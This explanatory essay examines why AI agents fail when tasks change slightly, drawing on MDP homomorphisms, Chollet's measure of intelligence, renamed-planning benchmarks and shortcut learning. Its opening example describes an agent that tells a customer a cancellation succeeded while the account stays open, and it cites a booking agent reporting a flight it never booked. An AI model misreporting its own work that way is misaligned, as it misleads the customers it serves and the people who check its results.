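# Why AI agents fail to carry a good procedure over to slightly changed circumstances, and how human abstraction differs

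## Small changes on the surface and small changes in the problem

An AI agent is a language model that reads output from its environment, chooses an action, and repeats these steps until the task is over. Agents write software, shop online and answer customers. Many solve a task well but fail when a single detail of it changes. Psychologists have studied similar failures in people for decades, so it is not obvious how much of the problem is specific to machines.

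Suppose a customer of a phone company writes "cancel my subscription" to an AI agent. The agent looks up the account, calls a tool named cancel_subscription and confirms the cancellation. If the next customer writes "end my plan", and programmers have renamed the tool end_plan, the agent should still follow the same procedure. But suppose the wording and the tool stay the same, and the company has stopped closing accounts with an unpaid balance. The agent should now check for a balance and collect it before cancelling. If it repeats the old steps, an account with a balance will stay open, and the agent may still tell the customer that the cancellation succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* draws the same distinction between what an agent reports and what it achieves. Its example is a flight-booking agent that may say it has booked a flight, although success depends on whether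 the database holds a reservation.

Counted in characters, the renaming is the bigger change. But only the rule about balances alters what the agent has to do.

A *procedure* is a way of choosing actions that solves a task, and it is optimal if no other procedure does better on the stated goal. *Surface features* are the names, layout, wording and appearance that can change without changing which procedure works. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such changes, including a database returning its fields in another order, a date arriving in another format, and a customer saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". *Structure* is the set of relations among states, actions and goals that determines which procedure works.

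Which properties are superficial depends on the goal. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) gives the example of a table of toy blocks, each with a colour and a letter. The letters are irrelevant if the goal is to fetch a green block, and the colours are irrelevant if the goal is to fetch block B. So nobody can list the superficial properties in advance and train an agent to ignore them.

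Machine-learning researchers would call both of the phone company's changes *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use (the new situations are called "out-of-distribution"). In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) sort tests of learning agents by whether the test environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. This distinction is useful but too coarse for the present question, because it puts a new tool name and a new payment rule in the same category.

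The *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it observations, runs its actions and controls what it remembers. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and the model together. A failure may therefore come from either.

### Four cases

Two agents could both learn the cancellation task, but in different ways. A surface-matching agent repeats the procedure that went with the most similar-looking situation, while a structure-recognising agent keeps track of the conditions its procedure depends on.

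| | Structure the same | Structure changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Surface the same** | The original task again. Both agents cancel the subscription. | An unpaid balance now blocks the cancellation. The surface-matching agent repeats the old steps and fails; the structure-recognising agent collects the balance first. |
| **Surface changed** | "End my plan", with a renamed tool. The surface-matching agent finds no match and may fail; the structure-recognising agent does what it did before. | New names and the new balance rule together. The surface-matching agent probably fails, but either change could be the cause. |

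When nothing changes, the two agents take the same actions and get the same score, so repeating the test will not distinguish them. This matters in practice because developers often test an agent in the environment that supplied its training data. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models after *fine-tuning*, or further training, to imitate recorded *trajectories*, which are records of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions on one attempt. They renamed the available actions and kept everything else the same, including the description of what each action does. On a simulated shopping site, a fine-tuned model called AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with the original names, 4.44 with synonyms and 3.08 with meaningless symbols. GPT-3.5, which had not had that training, scored lower than AgentLM-14B with the original names, at 46, but much higher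 with synonyms, at 56.4, and with symbols, at 50.5.

These are old models, and the pattern has exceptions. GPT-5 mini, also without the special training, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 on the same site once the names were meaningless. Newer evidence from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 general-purpose models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, is more reassuring. Most of the models performed almost as well when the format of their tools changed. Rewording the instructions still hurt some models much more than others, which is surprising for language models.

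Renaming the tools shows whether an agent recognizes that the problem is still the same. To find out whether it notices that the problem has changed, a tester has to keep the names and change a rule behind them. Both tests are needed. An agent that always repeated its last procedure, regardless of what the tools were called, would pass every renaming test, but when a rule changed it would leave the phone company's customers with open accounts. An agent that started from scratch each time might cope with changed rules, but it would gain nothing from experience.

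Researchers have built both kinds of test. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), ten of the twenty games change what the player sees from one round to the next but keep the core rule. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite with agents that work at a computer's command line. It keeps the instruction and the grading fixed but breaks one unstated assumption, for example by making a directory that used to accept new files read-only. It measures the *adaptation gap*, the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on the versions with a changed environment. A small gap doesn't necessarily show that an agent adapts well, because, as Kirk and colleagues note about a similar measure, a system performing at chance in both settings has a gap of zero.

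The goal can also change while the scene stays the same. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf in a room that also has a desk. The scene suggests putting the book on the shelf, which is wrong if the instruction said desk. In one case recorded in the paper, a fine-tuned model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer. Nothing was hidden from that model, whereas an agent can find out about the read-only directory only by trying to write a file or by checking first.

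### Markov decision processes and homomorphisms

For tasks simple enough to write down in full, mathematics can make "same structure" exact. The usual model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, write it as five items, $\langle S, A, \Psi, P, R\rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $A$ the set of actions.
- $\Psi$ lists which actions are available in which states.
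- $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and the route by which the agent got there makes no difference. A procedure, in this setting, is a *policy*: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ (a number below 1) for every step of delay. The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

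$$V^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a)+\gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from its best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The equation does not depend on the names of the states or actions.

A *homomorphism* from one MDP to another is a translation that keeps the rewards and the transitions. It consists of a map $f$, which sends each state of the original problem to a state of the new one, and a map $g_s$ for every state $s$, which sends the actions available there to actions in the new problem. Several states may land on the same target. Write $[s']_f$ for the group of all states that land where $s'$ does. The translation has to satisfy two conditions for all states and actions:

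$$P'(f(s),g_s(a),f(s'))=\sum_{s''\in[s']_f}P(s,a,s'')$$

$$R'(f(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a)$$

The chance of reaching a state in the new problem has to equal the total chance of reaching any state in the corresponding group in the old one, and matching actions have to give the same reward.

The action map may differ from state to state. Ravindran and Barto draw a square grid that is symmetric about its diagonal, with cells A and B as mirror images. Going east from A brings the agent one step closer to the goal, as does going north from B. A homomorphism can merge A and B into one cell and treat "east from A" and "north from B" as the same move. If "east" had to translate to the same move in every cell, the grid would not get any smaller.

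An optimal policy for the smaller problem can be carried over to the larger one through such a map because matching states have the same optimal value. If we start by guessing that every state in both problems is worth 0 and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, the guesses converge on the true optimal values as long as $\gamma$ is below 1. In each round, matching states get the same number, because their rewards agree and so do their chances of moving to each group of states, so their final values agree too. An action that is best in the smaller problem therefore corresponds to actions that are best in the larger one, and the agent can take those. Ravindran and Barto call this *lifting* the policy. (Where several actions translate to the same one, their version divides the probability equally among them.) If two tasks map onto the same smaller problem, solving that problem once is enough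 for both.

All this assumes that someone has found the map. Ravindran notes that finding the smallest equivalent problem is NP-hard in general, which means no known method stays fast on every case as problems grow. So we can't expect a person or a machine to spot every hidden equivalence.

The conditions are also very strict, and real tasks rarely meet them to the letter. Ravindran and Barto therefore define an approximate version, in which grouped actions may differ a little and the smaller problem uses their average. They prove that the lifted policy then loses at most

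$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_{r'}\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

where $K_r$ is the largest error in the rewards, $K_p$ the largest total error in the transition probabilities from any one state and action, and $\delta_{r'}$ the range of rewards in the smaller problem. To get a feel for it, suppose that going east in the grid works 90% of the time and going north 80%. The average is 85%, so $K_p$ is 0.1 (an error of 0.05 in the chance of moving and another 0.05 in the chance of staying put). With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward range of 1 and no error in the rewards, the bound comes to 9. That is no guarantee at all for a task with a single reward of 1, even though the true loss may be nothing. How much a small difference matters depends on where in the problem it falls.

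### A corridor with a key and a door

In a simple example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells. A key lies in the leftmost cell, and a locked door fills the rightmost. The agent can move left or right. It picks up the key by stepping onto it and finishes the task by stepping into the door with the key. If it tries the door without the key, it stays where it is. A state is the agent's position and whether it has the key. There are seven states before the finish and two moves in each, which gives fourteen state-action pairs.

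The best route goes left twice and then right four times, six moves in all. Let finishing be worth 1, and multiply by 0.9 for every move, the last one included. The start is then worth $0.9^6$, or about 0.53. (The Bellman equation above leaves the first move undiscounted and would give 0.59, but the comparisons below come out the same either way.)

Renaming the key a badge and the door a gate changes every label that mattered, but all fourteen pairs behave as before. The map $f$ sends "has the badge" to "has the key", both conditions hold trivially, and the same six moves are still best.

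Mirroring the corridor, so that the key is on the right and the door on the left, also preserves the structure, but the agent has to swap left and right in its moves. An agent that had memorised "left, left, right, right, right, right" would bump into the door, turn round, collect the key and run out of moves at the wrong end of the corridor. The procedure "fetch the key, then go to the door" would still work.

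If the door is unlocked but the corridor stays the same, one of the fourteen state-action pairs changes. Moving right from the cell beside the door now finishes the task without the key. The best route takes two moves, so the start is worth $0.9^2$, or 0.81. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) restates the result that matching states must have equal optimal values, so no homomorphism can match this start with the old one. The old route still ends at the door, but it takes six moves and earns 0.53, about a third less than the agent could have earned.

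Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, built this change into a grid world for testing learning agents and observed that an agent that does not explore may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. In the corridor, an agent following the old route always has the key when it reaches the cell beside the door, so it never encounters the one pair that changed. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that in such grids the change is not directly observable, and the agent has to run into it.

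If the door was open during training and is now locked, an agent that follows its old two-move route will run into the locked door. It will fail if it keeps pushing, but it at least has evidence that something has changed. Balloch and colleagues call a change a barrier if it lengthens the best solution, a shortcut if it shortens it, and a delta if it leaves the length the same, as when a different key opens the door. Their "shortcut" is a real improvement in the route, whereas in machine learning the word more often means a misleading cue. An agent's success rate will usually drop after a barrier or a delta, but it can stay at 100% after a shortcut because the outdated procedure still works.

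For that reason it helps to count steps as well as successes, because a model that succeeds more often can also take more steps. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models on a harder game of keys and doors, in which the agent sees only a small window of the grid, some of what it sees is wrong, and the rules change during play. On the smallest grids, Gemini 3 Pro finished half of its games and took 43 steps on average, while GPT-5 mini finished only 34% but took 23 steps. These averages cover finished games only, so GPT-5 mini's may be lower partly because it finished the easier games. Newer models have since replaced all five.

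A wasteful route is not always a mistake, either. In the corridor, an agent that tries the door first finishes in two moves if the door is open and in nine if it is locked, which is worth 0.81 or 0.39. Fetching the key first is worth 0.53 in both cases. Trying the door first is therefore better only if the chance that it is open is above roughly one in three. On a single run, an agent with good reason to expect a locked door is right to fetch the key first. If it will walk the corridor many times, trying the door becomes more worthwhile, because a failed try adds three moves only once, while finding the door open saves four moves on every later run.

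Kirk and colleagues give the standard formalism for tasks in which the agent sees less than the full state, the *partially observable* MDP. The policy receives an observation produced by the state, and two different states can produce the same observation. For example, a locked door and an unlocked door may look identical. An agent that walks past such a door has not necessarily failed to recognise anything. It is fairer to criticise an agent that has evidence of the difference and carries on as before.

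### Why agents might make these errors

Researchers have offered four explanations, which could all be partly true but point to different remedies. The first is that agents lack abstraction: they match a situation to patterns they have met before and never work out which relations the procedure depends on. The second is that training rewards *shortcuts*, cues that predict the right action in the training data without determining it. Liu and colleagues note that the same recorded action can fit both checking the task and merely continuing a familiar sequence. The third is that agents can abstract, but the harness discards what they learned before they can use it again. The fourth is that people also depend on surface resemblance, so the weakness is not specific to machines.

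## The view that agents match patterns instead of recognising the problem

People who think agents lack abstraction usually agree that agents are skilled. But they suspect that agents mostly reuse responses that accompanied similar problems in the past, rather than working the problem out.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

François Chollet, then at Google, turned this doubt into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a chosen range of tasks. *Priors* are the useful information about a task that the system starts with. *Experience* is the useful information it receives while learning, counting only what is new to it, so a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing. *Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the behaviour that worked in training has to change before it works in the test:

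$$GD=\frac{H(\text{Sol}\mid\text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Sol is the shortest program that does well enough in the test, and $H(\text{Sol})$ is its length. TrainSol is the shortest program that does best in training. The numerator is the length of the shortest program that turns TrainSol into a program that passes the test. If TrainSol already passes, the difficulty is zero.

If the key was always on the left in training, the memorised list of six moves may well be the shortest program that works in the corridor with the key and the door. A program that looks for the key would also work in the mirrored corridor, but it is longer, and nothing in training rewarded the extra length. Chollet argues more generally that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program, so the simplest behaviour that fits the past is often the wrong one to keep.

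Leaving out some weights, each task then contributes to a system's intelligence roughly as follows:

$$\frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

Chollet doesn't infer intelligence from skill alone, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. On his measure, a system that needs ten times as much prior information and experience as another to reach the same skill scores a tenth as much. He doesn't think people generalise perfectly either. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

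Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no method finds the shortest program in every case. Chollet instead designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the best systems scored above 96% on the first version and 84.6% on the harder second one. The survey suggests that large computing budgets might still be masking a weakness in reasoning, but Chollet's denominator counts information, not computing. The number of examples a system uses is therefore more relevant, and the winners of a 2025 competition with tight limits on computing used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24% on the second version.

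*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, and Chollet says that other definitions may be valid. A bigger difficulty for the present question is that a slow learner can still end up with the right abstraction, so low efficiency is a reason to suspect pattern matching but doesn't establish it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, draws a similar contrast. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a podcast interview released on 25 November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagined two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the second practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever agreed and said that models are more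 like the first.

Sutskever thinks evolution may have given people a head start in sight and movement. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so he suspects that people are better at learning than AI models. He is well placed to judge, though he offered no measurements.

### Approximate retrieval and the renamed blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, gave the view its best-known name, "universal approximate retrieval", in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Unlike a database, which returns stored records exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text. The continuation may be new, and even correct, without any step that checks it. Kambhampati compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. Interviewers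 may have learned something about the first candidates they asked, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

If a model retrieves plans by their wording, it should do worse when the words change. Kambhampati's group tested this in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). They used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a hand builds given stacks by moving one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. They gave models the full rules and 600 problems with three to five blocks, then replaced the words with unrelated ones. In this version, called Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means picking a block up from the table and "feast" means lifting it off another block.

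*PlanBench* (2022) prints the disguised rules in full, and they are complete, though strange to read. You can attack an object only if "Province" and "Planet" are true of it and "Harmony" holds. Afterwards those three facts are false and "Pain" is true of the object. In the original terms, you can pick up a block only if it is clear and on the table and your hand is empty, and afterwards your hand is holding the block. A careful reader could solve the puzzle without discovering that it is about blocks. This is a pure renaming in the sense of the first section, so every plan carries over.

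GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems with the ordinary words, 1 with the disguised words and none when random strings replaced the words. Conventional planning programs, which search through the rules symbolically, perform the same whatever the names are. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) added that GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the prompt explained how to translate them back. That is hard to explain if the model could plan and failed only because of the vocabulary.

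The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because they tried only ordinary Blocksworld problems, not the disguised version. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 produced a valid plan, but we don't know how badly words like "attack" and "feast" would have affected their planning.

The 2024 paper also tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 587 of 600 problems in their ordinary wording, 317 when the words were disguised and 224 when they were replaced with random strings. Kambhampati and his colleagues had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but after these results they called o1 an "approximate reasoner".

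Newer models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested them in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, since updated with 2026 results) on 360 newly generated tasks of eight kinds. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. An automatic checker verified every plan. The table combines their results with the earlier ones for random names.

| Model | Tasks | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Share kept |
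|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small Blocksworld problems | 210 | 0 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 600 small Blocksworld problems | 587 | 224 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 tasks of eight kinds | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 tasks of eight kinds | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 tasks of eight kinds | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 tasks of eight kinds | 245 | 231 | 94% |

With ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best conventional planner in the comparison, which solved 234 tasks. It wrote much longer chains of reasoning to solve the tasks with random names, so even this model gets some help from familiar words.

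In its written reasoning on the renamed tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified the known puzzle behind four of the eight kinds of task and never identified the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from the way boxes move on a grid. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the kinds it identified and from 141 to 134 on the kinds it didn't. If it were only recalling solutions to known puzzles, the drop should have been much larger where it failed to identify the puzzle.

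Not every recent result is as good. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, also updated since then) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of a sample of Mystery Blocksworld problems unaided, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. But GPT-5.4 also solved only 21% of a set of warehouse problems with ordinary names, so the disguised names can't be the main cause of its low score. GPT-5 mini, which is smaller and older, averaged 77% over the four planning sets, against about 28% for GPT-5.4. I would be surprised if the larger model really plans worse. More likely, the settings limited how long it reasoned.

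### Examples that have to match, and methods that stop working

A planner can write out the whole plan in advance, whereas an agent has to act step by step. Many early agents used *ReAct*, a style of prompting in which the model sees a few solved examples and then alternates written thoughts with actions. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) investigated which part of ReAct accounted for its performance. They used AlfWorld, a text game with six kinds of household task, such as putting an object somewhere or heating food. The standard prompt contains two solved examples of the same kind of task the agent is given.

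Replacing the thoughts in the examples with an empty phrase about taking a deep breath raised GPT-4's score from 27% to 37% but lowered Claude Opus's from 57% to 30%. Scores fell much further when both examples came from a different kind of task, from 57% to 7% for Claude Opus, from 27% to 3% for GPT-4 and from 51% to 5% for GPT-3.5 Instruct.

Some of this may be because the prompt introduces the game in a line or two and teaches its commands through the examples. If no example shows food being heated, the model may not know how to phrase that command. But this can't explain another result. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two objects there, although the commands were the same.

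All these models date from 2024 or earlier. The closest recent evidence comes from Corrêa and colleagues, whose prompts also contained two worked examples, both from other kinds of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved two thirds of the tasks, but unlike the AlfWorld models, it had the complete rules.

In Mystery Blocksworld the familiar plan still works under its new names, but *MATH-Perturb* (2025) includes problems edited so that the familiar method fails. It takes 279 hard competition problems and makes two variants of each, a simple one where the usual method still works and a hard one where it doesn't. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of $x^2-6x+11$. The usual method finds the lowest point of the curve, at $x=3$, and gives 2. Changing the 11 to 15 is a simple edit. Requiring $x$ to be at least 5 is a hard one, because it rules out the lowest point and changes the answer to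 6.

On the hard variants, o1-mini lost about 16 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. In some of the wrong answers, the models applied the old method without checking whether it still fitted. However, the hard variants also require harder mathematics, so even a model that detected every edit would have lost some points. Both models date from 2024. Their successors are much better at mathematics and have probably narrowed the gap, but better scores on unaltered problems don't show that they have.

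### What the network contains

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that such failures follow from how neural networks represent things. *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gives the example of a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, it also gives odd numbers a final 0. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output always equals the input. Marcus thinks this takes symbols, meaning variables that can hold any value and rules that apply to whatever they hold. He also thinks that a reliable agent needs an explicit model of the world, a lasting record of objects and their properties that it updates as things change. He points out that a language model can recite the rules of chess and still make an illegal move, because it keeps no such record of the board.

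The network's answer fits the even numbers as well as the human answer does. The two learners differ in which of the possible rules they tend to learn.

Vafa and colleagues made that preference measurable in their 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately, then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have done this easily, but what this network had learned about orbits did not carry over to forces. Its predicted forces were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that matched them, they got physically meaningless laws that differed between samples of solar systems.

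They saw something similar with the board game Othello. Their networks tended to treat different positions as the same if the same next moves were legal in both. That grouping is good enough for predicting a legal move, which was the training task, but it discards information needed for other tasks. In the language of the first section, the networks had merged states that any homomorphism for those other tasks must keep separate.

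Kumar and colleagues made a more speculative case the same year, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and the other came from ordinary training. Changing single connections in the Picbreeder network changed the skull in sensible ways, such as opening its mouth. Doing the same in the conventionally trained network distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues say this second network has a *fractured entangled representation*, meaning that it stores what should be one piece of knowledge in several disconnected places and mixes up things that should be separate. If large models are like this, they could answer familiar tasks perfectly but fail when a task requires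 changing one feature and leaving the rest alone.

These experiments show that accurate output doesn't guarantee a reusable abstraction, which is the view's central claim, but they don't show that current agents lack such abstractions. A network trained to draw a single skull gains little from learning what a mouth is, whereas a language model trains on millions of different tasks. To solve a planning problem full of random strings, a model must let arbitrary names stand for objects and actions and keep track of what is true of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro does this well without a built-in symbolic system, so meeting Marcus's requirement can't depend on having separate machinery.

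*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) suggests that the two generalise differently. On this account, pattern recognition gives similar outputs for similar inputs. In step-by-step reasoning, each step can depend on the question and a short stretch of recent text while ignoring earlier text. If so, a model could chain familiar steps into a solution unlike any it has seen.

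### Long puzzles and misread questions

Critics of the view often say the tests are unfair. The best-known dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size the models failed completely, even when the prompt contained the algorithm.

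Alex Lawsen replied that the scoring had conflated different kinds of failure. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n-1$ moves, so large towers need answers longer than some models can print. Models could write a short program to generate the moves when he asked for one. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, had no solution at the larger sizes, and the models had scored zero for failing to find one. Marcus accepted the point about length but noted that models already failed with eight disks, which require only 255 moves.

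Later results favour the critics. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems unaided, and in experiments by Corrêa and colleagues GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. A taller tower is also an odd test of abstraction, because the procedure stays the same and a model that has learned it perfectly can still make a mistake somewhere in several hundred moves.

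An agent may also get an altered question wrong because it read the question differently than intended. La Malfa and colleagues found such a case in a trip-planning test whose answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini lost marks because they counted it only for the city of departure, which is a reasonable reading. Similarly, a person who sees a famous puzzle with one odd detail may take the detail for a typo and answer the original puzzle.

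This objection doesn't work against every result. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a single condition to each goal, and stated the rules in a formal notation to exclude other readings. o1-preview correctly called 27 unsolvable. For 54 it produced a complete plan that could not work, and for the rest it gave an empty plan without explanation. The altered problems looked almost identical to the originals, and in most cases the model responded as if they were still solvable. It was an early preview model, though, and its successors may well do better.

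### What would refute the view

An agent that recognises the problem should do as well on Kambhampati's renaming test with random names as with ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close, so retrieval by wording can no longer explain what the strongest models do. An agent that reliably finds the right procedure from the relations among states, actions and goals has recognised the problem in the sense that matters here, however it acquired the ability. Defenders of the pattern-matching view could still call this retrieval by structure, made possible by seeing so many plans that the model no longer needs the names. But if they count every success as retrieval from a larger memory, no observation could refute their view.

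A version of the view that can still be tested concerns how agents learn and respond to change. An agent would refute it if, across many environments unlike any in its training, the agent learned a procedure from about as much experience as a person needs, kept the procedure when the names changed, and dropped it when a condition it depended on changed. The two edits would have to leave the task equally difficult, which the hard variants in MATH-Perturb do not, and the testers would have to confirm that the agent had seen evidence of the change. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's puzzles, bears on the learning half because it consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Testing the other half requires changing a game's rules after the agent has learned to win it.

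## The view that training rewards shortcuts

A model may be able to recognise a problem by its structure but rely on an easier cue, because that cue was enough to get everything right in training. People who favour this explanation attribute the failure to the habits that training reinforced, and they can accept that the model is able to abstract.

### Two rules with the same loss

When developers fine-tune an agent by imitation, they take a situation from a recorded trajectory and adjust the model so that the recorded response becomes more probable. The situation consists of the task description $g$ and the rest of the context $c$, which includes the history, the current observation and the available actions. For $N$ recorded responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the training loss is

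$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid g_i,c_i)$$

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each recorded response. Two models that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

Suppose that every customer in the phone company's records who asked to cancel had paid in full. The records then fit both the rule "check the balance and cancel if it is zero" and the rule "cancel as soon as the account is open." Both rules predict every recorded action with certainty, so both have a loss of zero. Once a model has learned the second rule, learning the first can't reduce its loss, even with a million more trajectories of the same kind.

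A few exceptions in the data help only a little. If one customer in a hundred owed money and the recorded agent collected it first, the careless rule does best by giving cancelling a probability of 99% and collecting 1%. Its average loss is then about 0.056, while the careful rule's is still zero. For comparison, a model that gives each of two equally common actions a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Learning the careful rule would now lower the loss, but by less than most other things the model could learn.

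Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their simplest demonstration, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules can separate them: shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. People go by shape, but a standard fully connected network went by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes moved.

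The training pictures were consistent with classifying by position. When the data fit more than one rule, the learner's *inductive bias*, the set of assumptions that make some rules easier for it to learn than others, determines which one it learns. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used position. Geirhos and colleagues also point to the loss function and the optimiser. The usual loss for classification lets a network stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, and the usual optimisers tend to find simple functions.

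### Cues that the agent produces itself

Agents face a further difficulty because their actions change what they see next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Since braking usually lasts for a while, the light predicts braking well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better.

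Extra information can make a driving network worse at driving. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a realistic driving simulator that compare a network given the car's recent path with one that wasn't. The network given the path predicted held-out human driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when the networks did the driving, it went about half as far as the other network and had nearly twice as many collisions. A test on held-out recordings can't reveal this kind of mistake, because a human is driving in the recordings and the misleading cue still works.

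*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the most common form of the problem, in which an imitator that can see its history learns to repeat its previous action. The paper calls this the copycat problem. A language-model agent usually has all its earlier actions in its prompt, so it has the same cue. The problem also persists in robotics. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), general-purpose robot models still tie actions to camera viewpoints and ignore their instructions, and each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert. Some researchers blame changes in the inputs caused by the agent's own actions, rather than causal confusion, but the practical hazard is the same.

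De Haan and colleagues propose collecting evidence that separates the rules. They train one network on randomly masked inputs, so that it learns a policy for every possible subset of cues. They then either run these policies to see which earn the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. For example, a driver asked about a scene with the brake light on and an empty road would say to keep driving. That answer provides evidence against the brake-light rule that hours of ordinary recordings can't.

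### Agents that act without a task

To look for a similar weakness in language-model agents, Liu and colleagues collected 400 situations from partway through episodes in three simulated environments: the text games ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments), and the shopping site WebShop. They replaced the task description in each situation with "xxxx" and kept everything else. The prompt asked the model to think, then either act or ask the user a question. Five models each responded ten times to every situation.

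GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted without asking what the task was in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had similar rates, and the three Qwen models acted in at least 88% of their responses in all three environments.

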